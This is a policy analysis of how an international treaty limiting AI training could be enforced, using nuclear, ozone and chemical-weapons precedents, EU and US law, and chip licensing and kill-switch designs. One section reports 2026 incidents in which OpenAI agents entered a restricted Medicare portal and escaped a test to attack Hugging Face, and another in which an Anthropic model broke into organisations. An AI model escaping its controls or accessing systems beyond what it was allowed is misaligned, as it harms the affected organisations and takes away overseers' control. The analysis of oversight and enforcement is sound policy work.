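North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power stations. International inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. Miller says that Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and that North Korea then broke the spirit of the deal by secretly starting to enrich uranium.

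North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme that year, more than three years after the withdrawal. These early measures were aimed mainly at weapons and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its oil imports. North Korea's official trade collapsed, but it kept building weapons, and by 2025 outside analysts thought it had about 50 warheads.

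The treaty and the freeze probably delayed North Korea's nuclear weapons. North Korea first tested one 21 years after joining the treaty, but it may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two by the early 1990s, so the delay was perhaps closer to a decade. The freeze also halted work on two larger reactors, which were never finished and could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

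The sanctions on North Korea are still legally in force, but enforcement later weakened because the states responsible for it no longer agreed. A UN panel of experts had monitored the sanctions since 2009 and published evidence of smuggling at sea and other evasion, but the Security Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which by then was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries later set up a replacement outside the UN, but neither Russia nor China takes part.

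The technical body in the MIRI draft would be permanent, so no one could shut it down by refusing to renew it. But the Executive Council would have to adopt the body's budget unanimously, so either the United States or China could still cripple it by blocking the budget.

A ten-year delay would be worth a lot if researchers used it to learn how to control a superintelligence. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in what happens when the delay ends. As the If Anyone Builds It website notes, North Korea has never used its bombs, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. Other countries can live with a hostile government that has nuclear weapons and is afraid to use them. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a holdout creating even one superintelligence to "a mass thermonuclear exchange", so a policy that failed only once, as late as it did with North Korea, would still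 be a complete failure.

### Nuclear states that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. How much pressure they faced depended largely on how useful they were to the United States.

India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and later cut India off from most nuclear trade. The cutoff slowed India's civilian nuclear industry, but India built its own reactors and tested again in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rules at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a partner against China. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but restored it when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut aid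 again in 1990, after those forces had left, and never imposed comparable penalties on Israel.

Members of an AI coalition would be tempted to exempt their partners from sanctions. Some of the countries best able to build large data centres are close American partners, and the United States might hesitate to punish one of them if it also wanted that country's oil, military bases or votes. China might hesitate to punish Russia. A holdout that expected an exemption would have less reason to fear sanctions, even if the agreed penalties were severe.

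### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful trade measures against holdouts were those of the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 its members could not import ozone-damaging chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries either. Members also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from holdouts. A country that followed the rules without joining could apply for an exemption.

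As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive, because a holdout lost both its suppliers and its customers. Members also encouraged developing countries to join by giving them ten extra years to comply and, in 1990, setting up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, joined in 1991 and 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

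The MIRI draft combines the same elements, and its ban on AI services from holdouts closely resembles the ban on refrigerators. The ban might well persuade a country to join if it mainly wanted to sell ordinary AI products. But governments gave up ozone-damaging chemicals at little cost because industry soon had substitutes that cooled food just as well, and no substitute would give a government what it hopes to get from a superintelligence. A government that expected a superintelligence to make its country the most powerful in the world would not worry much about losing export markets for a few years.

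### Which holdouts pressure could stop

Most countries have no advanced chip industry and depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Economic pressure would probably keep nearly all of them from starting a serious project, and Miller's evidence suggests that many would not try. The pressure could work for decades, as it has with nuclear weapons, but only while the United States and China both apply it and make few exceptions.

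An isolated country such as North Korea has less to fear from sanctions, but it would struggle to get chips. If it started with few and smuggled in only a few thousand more, the coalition might hold it back for several years, or perhaps more than a decade if the ban on research also remained effective. Without that ban, better algorithms could make a small stock of chips dangerous within a few years.

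A rich country that already had a hundred thousand advanced chips when it refused to join would be much harder to pressure. It could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months, or four by the drafters' faster estimate. Most of its chips would still work by then, and sanctions rarely change a determined government's mind that quickly. The coalition would need to recruit such countries before the limits took effect, which is why the MIRI team calls their membership vital.

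Neither method would stop the United States or China. China can make its own AI chips, American companies design most of the others, and each country already has enough chips for prohibited training. If either left the agreement, it could also sell chips to other holdouts, and the coalition would lose much of its power over them.

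## Enforcing limits on companies

Economic pressure would not stop the United States or China, but either government could stop a company on its own territory within hours. Police can arrest the directors and seize the chips, the electricity supplier can cut off the data centre, and the company has no army to resist. The chance that a response stops the project, *s* in the earlier formula, is close to 1. When a government fails to stop a company, it is usually because the government lacks the legal authority, moves too slowly or does not want to act.

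A government can act quickly against a company when it has the authority and the will. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. American and European officials face tighter legal limits.

The power to stop the work matters more than the power to fine when enforcing a limit on AI. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion expects a forbidden model to earn it an extra $10 billion. A fine of 3% of revenue, the European maximum, would cost it $1.5 billion, so even if it were certain to be fined, it would still expect to gain $8.5 billion. If officials halt the training run, the company gets neither the model nor the extra revenue. Prison is also a stronger deterrent than a fine, because executives can't pass it on to shareholders.

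### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of the most powerful models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also require a developer to withdraw a model already on sale. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

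The powers are better suited to protecting European customers than to enforcing a limit on training. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. A forbidden training run would take place entirely in that period. Even if the lawyers are wrong, the Commission cannot send police to a data centre in California. It can threaten to close the European market to a foreign company, but this is a form of economic pressure and has the same weaknesses as trade sanctions.

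### Proposals in the United States

No American federal law limits the size of a training run. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The toughest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department set rules. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who break the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

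The pause proposed by Sanders would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This is ten times the Strict Threshold in the MIRI draft, so a company could obey the American pause and still put the United States in breach of a treaty like MIRI's. To prevent this, Congress would have to set the same threshold as the treaty.

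The permanent ban has no such figure and would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The objection is reasonable, since current models match skilled people at many tasks. A vague definition also makes prosecution harder, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not clearly state what is illegal. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that a training run exceeded a fixed number of operations.

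Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Cappelletti also reports that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it, so a company that planned to break such a law might have trouble hiding the plan from the authorities.

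Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a much weaker draft in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

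The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

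The draft would be a poor way to enforce a treaty, as its critics say. If a company broke the treaty by secretly exceeding a training limit, the government could not block its model without also proving that a catastrophe was close. By the time the government had that proof, the company might have finished training the model and copied it.

There is still good reason to involve judges, because a president who could close any laboratory on his own authority could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told the critics that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has also promised to rewrite the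 part that overrides state laws. A law implementing a treaty could keep the judge but have them decide a simpler question, whether the training run had passed the limit. American courts can already issue temporary orders within days, sometimes within hours, and hold a full hearing afterwards.

### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The companies promised controls on their most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for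 later federal legislation.

The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company simply for breaking it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they need (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The accord may still have some indirect legal effect, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. A regulator could sue a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them, but a company could avoid that risk by promising less. The accord also does not limit what anyone may train.

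### What followed the incidents of 2026

The misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) in 2026 is the best available evidence of how quickly governments respond to a company. In June, one agent entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, a large group of agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The incidents broke no limit on training, because none exists, but both were serious enough to make several governments act.

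| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal |
| July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI informs the Australian agency that runs the portal |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
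| 9 October | The European Commission says it has sent its first requests for information |
| Mid-October | The US Federal Trade Commission confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) says OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials then caused further delays. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly rebuked OpenAI about two weeks after the notification.

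Laws that require companies to report incidents could shorten such delays, but the existing ones have gaps. A California law in force since January requires big developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to KQED. It generally counts a loss of control as critical only if someone dies or is injured, so it probably did not cover the Medicare breach. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required a report in that case but might not require one in future cases.

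Investigators with legal powers learned much more than the public had known. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to them that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic (whose own model had broken into three organisations) first handed over documents voluntarily. In its investigation of both companies, the Commission began making formal requests after the AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

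The American cases rest on general laws against bad business practices. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive conduct. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

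California also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. In either case, the order to change practices would probably matter more than the money.

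California served its subpoena 71 days after OpenAI's announcement and sued 118 days after it. By the MIRI drafters' figures, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about the time California took to sue. By early December, none of the governments involved had stopped OpenAI from training new models. The company tightened its test environments and their internet access, but it chose those measures itself.

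This pace is normal for a complicated case against a company with good lawyers, and California had to adapt old laws to a new problem. With a clear limit and inspectors on site, California could have moved faster. But the MIRI draft gives a state accused of a violation only five days to explain itself. If a government needed four months to get to court, other parties would struggle to tell whether it was trying to stop the company or protect it. Before the treaty took effect, each party would therefore need to pass a law that let officials halt a suspicious training run at once.

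### When the government protects the company

A government that wants to win the AI race may not want to enforce limits on its own companies. Cappelletti writes that one of the main arguments against strict American rules is the fear that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. A treaty that bound China too would weaken this argument but not remove it, because American officials who suspected a Chinese laboratory of cheating could quietly let an American one do the same.

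A state could stop enforcing the limits on its companies without announcing it. It could leave the regulator short of staff, accept a company's explanation without checking it, or settle for a small fine. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness, which makes it a convenient way to cheat.

International law holds a state responsible for private conduct in some cases. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ruled that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state once the country's leaders approved it and chose to prolong it. A government that openly backed a forbidden AI project would be in a similar position, but one that merely failed to stop a company would be harder to hold responsible. A treaty can remove this difficulty by making each party answerable for every forbidden training run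 on its territory, whoever carries it out. If the government then misses the deadline for stopping the company, other states can treat the government as the defector.

### When the company moves abroad

A company can also try to leave the country. Its researchers can travel and its model weights fit on a few disks, but a hundred thousand chips and their power supply are much harder to move. If it moved to another treaty member, that country would have the same duty to stop it. If it moved to a country outside the treaty, it would need to find enough chips there, while the coalition would be trying to keep that country from getting them.

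A government keeps some power over a company that leaves the country. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in China in 2017, moved from country to country and for years claimed to have no headquarters. The United States still secured a guilty plea and more than $4.3 billion from it in 2023, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in an American prison. Binance was exposed to American pressure because it had many American customers and needed access to dollars. An AI company would probably be exposed to pressure from its old country through investors, bank accounts and staff with families there. But the Binance case took years, and President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025.

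Governments faced a similar problem with private trade in nuclear technology. A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya, and a factory in Malaysia made some of the parts. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw such trade and control its exports. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, so that a company could not escape by moving to a country with no relevant law. But many governments were slow to carry out Resolution 1540. A country that wanted its own superintelligence would also welcome the company, and the coalition would then face a holdout with an experienced laboratory.

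### When the company works for a military

The usual domestic powers are of little use against a company that builds a forbidden system for its own government, because the officials who could prosecute the company work for that government. Russia, for example, had no reason to punish Novator for building the 9M729 missile, because the Russian armed forces wanted it. Regulators and courts may have no access to secret contracts, and an employee who reported the project could go to prison for revealing classified information. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

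Many companies would have both civilian and military customers, perhaps in the same data centre. A government could then refuse to admit inspectors because some of the work was secret, even if all of it was legal. Other states would have to decide whether the government was protecting weapons plans or hiding a banned training run. The Soviet Union did the reverse with Biopreparat, passing off weapons work as civilian.

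## Building enforcement into the chips

A government can protect a secret project from its own police and courts, and a strong one can endure sanctions, but the project still needs working chips. Some researchers therefore want chips that stop working when their owner breaks the rules. In most of the cases so far, the weak point was *r*, the chance that anyone responds to a violation. If engineers build the response into the hardware, it no longer depends on a government being willing to act afterwards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include expiring chip licences.

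### How an expiring licence would work

A chip licence is a short digital message that allows a chip to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares it to a temporary password. The licence expires after a set amount of computation or on a set date, and the chip then shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which controls everything that goes in or out. To renew a licence, several governments would each sign it with a secret key. The guarantee processor would check the signatures and block the AI chip unless all of them were valid. If they were, the AI chip could run until the next limit. Opening the enclosure would trigger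 sensors that erase the chip's own keys and could also blow tiny fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading the lock across the AI chip itself. Thousands of small circuits would each check for a valid licence and block an essential operation if there isn't one, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would add about half a percent to the 80 billion on an H100.

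Both designs stop the chip when a message fails to arrive. Petrie and colleagues say no other remote off-switch is reliable, because a chip's owner can block an order to stop.

A licence also reverses the effect of a veto. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council disable chips remotely, but the United States or China could veto an order against its own chips. If every signatory must sign each licence renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by not signing. Suppose three governments are each 20% likely to act against a violator, independently of one another. The chance that all three act is under 1%, but the chance that at least one does not sign is 49%.

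The mechanism has to shut chips down completely rather than slow them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which unlicensed chips fall to 1% of their normal speed. A hundred thousand H100s would then still do the work of a thousand at full speed, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in about a month.

### Hardware that reports and hardware that enforces

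The guarantee processor could instead be used only for reporting. It would keep signed records of the chip's work, which a developer could combine to prove that none of its models had exceeded a limit, without revealing the models. The developer could still exceed the limit or stop reporting, and other governments would then have to decide on a response, as with any other treaty.

Chips can enforce a limit by blocking forbidden work themselves. They can apply a fixed rule, such as a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or require a licence that governments may refuse. Only a fixed rule removes the political decision from enforcement. With a licence, the governments that sign it still decide, but the work stays blocked if they can't agree. Fixed rules are harder to write because a chip can count operations but can't detect how the results will be used. A cap on the size of training runs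 is one of the easier rules to write.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and proves to others that it has done so. If two governments each locked their chips for six months at a time, and always renewed with three months left, each would get at least three months' warning that the other meant to stop.

Enforcement isn't clearly the safer choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rivals for whom keeping an agreement is worth 1 and winning a race is worth *V*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and otherwise the first to defect wins with probability *w*. If losing is worth nothing, a state complies as long as

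*V*(1 − *q*)*w* < 1

With *V* at 1.5 and *q* at 10%, *w* has to stay below 74%. If the chips only report violations, *w* stays fairly close to 50%, because the rival can restart at once. But if the chips enforce the limit and one state secretly finds a way around the lock, only its rival's chips stay locked. If that raised *w* to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.2. The paper concludes that reporting alone would probably make an agreement more stable. However, that stability depends on both sides being free to race again, so it would do little to reassure anyone who expects the race to kill everyone.

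### Hostages and precommitments

In their commentary on the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues mention three stronger measures that could make withdrawal harder. They left all three out of the treaty text, which they say sticks to "minimal deterrence methods".

With mutual kill switches, American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's clusters that could shut them off permanently. This is an exchange of hostages, since a government that broke the agreement could expect to lose its own chips. If it retaliated, neither country would have any. Gan found that a threat to race in return can be hard to believe when racing is very dangerous, but the threat of a shutdown does not require anyone to race. However, because the shutdown is permanent, the other government could not restore the chips if the violator relented or the accusation was false. The owner might also block the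 shutdown signal, so a reliable kill switch would probably have to be an expiring licence.

Under shared licensing, all new chips would need continuing approval from several parties. This is a precommitment, because each government gives up in advance the ability to run its chips alone. A president who intends to keep the agreement might welcome this as a way to bind a less careful successor. A dispute would not destroy the chips, since a new licence would start them again.

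The third measure is to put important data centres in other countries, so that the host countries could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. A host could also cut the power, which requires no new chip technology. But the host would have to be willing to defy a great power, and it might be tempted to keep the chips for its own project. The owner would also be unlikely to run its secret military work there.

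Russia's foreign reserves show the limits of holding a country's assets hostage. Western governments and their allies froze about $300 billion of the reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The risk of losing the money had not prevented the invasion, and the freeze did not end the war.

### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose a country has 100,000 licensed H100s. Each licence lasts 90 days, and the expiry dates are spread evenly, so about 1,100 chips need renewal each day. The country announces that it is leaving the agreement, and the other signatories stop renewing at once. At the speed assumed earlier, its capacity falls as follows:

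| Days since the announcement | Chips still working | Computation since the announcement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 66,700 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 | 33,300 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 | 0 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The country can't finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but it passes the Strict Threshold within about seven hours. With a million chips, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in just over five weeks. If all the licences expired on the same day, the country could also double its computation by making its announcement just after a renewal.

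Shorter licences would help, but keeping 100,000 chips below the Strict Threshold would require licences of at most about 14 hours. A better solution is to combine the licence with a fixed rule that blocks large training runs until the licence runs out. The country would then have to break the lock to misuse its last 90 days.

Everyone would know this schedule in advance, which would leave time to negotiate but would also give a country planning to leave a strong reason to collect unlicensed chips before announcing its departure.

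### What exists in 2026

None of these systems is ready. Ansari rates off-switches in chips as technically plausible but without a working prototype, and control of training runs by several parties as speculative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licences as part of a global "pause button" for AI, but also acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

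Some of the technology this requires already exists. The H100 can check that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, carries a valid signature, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But these features protect commercial customers, and they would not stop a government that owns the chips and has years to study them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the companies started in January 2027, the controls would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but acknowledge the objection that it may come too late.

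Even a fully developed lock would need protection from tampering. Ansari argues that it should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do. Someone would then have to inspect the chips and decide how to respond to a broken seal, so enforcement would again depend partly on a political decision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns that a flaw in the chips' security could mean replacing millions of them.

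### Chips without locks

The world already has about 20 million frontier AI chips, by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Owners could refuse any update that added a licence. Scher and Thiergart think it could be very difficult to make such limits robust on existing hardware.

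Old chips wear out slowly. If a million escaped the scheme, about 100,000 would still work after ten years at the failure rate assumed earlier. The parties would still need monitored facilities for old chips, where inspectors could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for chips that inspectors have found. Cutting the power needs no new technology, but somebody has to order it, and the host government has to let the inspectors do it.

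A country that makes its own chips, such as China, can also leave the scheme gradually by producing new ones without locks. If it could make the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year, it would have 100,000 unlocked ones in about ten weeks. Other governments would probably notice, since the MIRI draft provides for monitors in known chip factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. The licence would still have lengthened breakout time from hours to months, but that helps only if other governments use those months to act.

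Licences would work much better against smugglers. Chips smuggled to a holdout would stop working when their licences expired, as long as the governments in the scheme knew which chips were missing and refused to renew those licences. This would fix one of the main weaknesses of export controls.

### Withholding licences in an unrelated dispute

A government that can switch off another country's chips might do so in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. The United States and China have both restricted supplies during trade disputes. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals after Trump raised tariffs. In May the United States told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a trade deal. The threat of a shutoff would be much greater if hospitals, banks and power companies depended on licensed chips.

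Requiring every signature makes enforcement easier, but it also makes abuse easier. If each of three signatories had a 5% chance each year of withholding renewals in an unrelated dispute, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14% in any year and 79% over ten years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting a majority extend existing licences, so that no single government can coerce the others. In this example, that would reduce the yearly risk of abuse to under 1%, but it would also reduce the chance of stopping a real violator from 49% to about 10%.

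Petrie and colleagues propose a kind of bill of rights for computing. Small clusters, and specific AI models that governments had approved as safe, would keep running even without a licence. A government could then stop a rival from training new models without shutting down the rival's hospitals. This would make blackmail much less of a threat, but it is technically very difficult, partly because nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections to these permanent permissions.

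### Whether a great power would accept a lock

Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative, since many states would refuse to give others that much power over them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any.

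A shared design might make chip-based enforcement easier to accept. Each chip could have two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and run only if both agreed, so neither country would have to trust a processor made by the other. A licence could instead show other governments what the chips are doing without giving them the right to refuse renewal. A great power might well accept that, but governments would again have to decide how to respond to a violation.

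Locks could close much of the enforcement gap for countries that import their chips. The coalition could coerce these countries at the time of sale, by refusing to sell them chips without locks. Once their older, unlocked chips had worn out or been put under guard, a violator would lose its computing capacity without anyone having to agree on sanctions.

The United States and China would have to accept the locks voluntarily. A government that wanted the option of building a superintelligence would have the same reasons to refuse the locks as to break a treaty, so for these two countries the scheme mostly moves the problem to when the agreement is signed. That is still a better time to deal with it, because neither country would be weeks away from finishing a forbidden system, and a government willing to comply could bind its successors, though not permanently. If a later government expelled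 the monitors from its chip factories and began producing unlocked chips, the other governments would have a few months to decide whether to stop it by force.

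## What a treaty and international law would permit by way of force

Governments with a few months to decide whether to stop a project by force would also have to decide whether they had the right to. Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty would give its members that right by permitting what it calls Protective Actions. Existing international law is much stricter. The two conflict mainly because the draft allows force against countries that never agreed to it, and long before anyone has suffered an attack.

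### What Article XII allows

Any member may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target can be a member, a state that has not joined, or a private group. The Executive Council can recommend an attack, but a member does not need its approval. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for complaints will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

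Any use of force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, treaty members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the offending project with cyberattacks, seize chip clusters, bomb hardware or disable the buildings that house it.

The article covers more than large training runs. Keeping chips outside monitored facilities, making chips without supervision and doing banned research can all justify an attack if the aim is superintelligence. That aim could be hard to prove, since a company might hide chips for other reasons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, deals with this by presuming that any unauthorised project that exceeds the training limits is an attempt to build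 a superintelligence, whatever its owner says it is for.

A state that attacks may not use the attack to annex territory, change a regime, take resources or pursue wider military goals. It must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is attacking and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the project has ended, when the target gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

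Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. Read literally, this promise also binds the member under attack. China would be agreeing in advance not to retaliate if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, provided the strike met the article's conditions. Neither great power seems likely to keep that promise.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can penalise the attacker as it would any other violator. But a council made up only of the United States and China, deciding unanimously, could not condemn an attack by either country without the attacker's own vote. In the website's version, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It decides such matters by majority,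 so eight votes could condemn an attack by any member.

Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Putting it in a written article also allows the treaty to set limits on force. They are trying to raise *r*, the chance of a response in the formula used earlier. The article might raise it somewhat, because a government that wanted to act would not have to argue that the treaty allowed it. But the article obliges nobody to act, so each member could still wait for another to take the risk.

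### Attacking a state that has left

Article XV of the draft lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires only 90 days' notice, whereas the draft sets a 12-month period in which the departing state must give up its chips. Once the state had left, the remaining members could still attack it and would regard it as having no right to AI infrastructure.

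Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, the Security Council's first sanctions on North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a precedent for this. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the resolution did not authorise force and the Council was using its powers under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. A state that leaves an ordinary treaty no longer has to obey it. The remaining members could agree among themselves to treat the departed state as a target, but in law it would be a holdout. Their legal case would therefore be strongest during the year-long notice period, while the state still had a duty to hand over its chips, which gives them a reason to act before that period ends.

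### The milder remedies of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The draft treaty takes much of its dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but differs from it on the use of force. The convention does not authorise one member to attack another. If a member does not correct a violation, the others can suspend its rights. They can recommend collective measures, including sanctions, when a violation does serious damage, and they refer the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

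Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and inspectors supervised the destruction of the stockpile it declared. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia blocked sanctions in the Security Council. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before.

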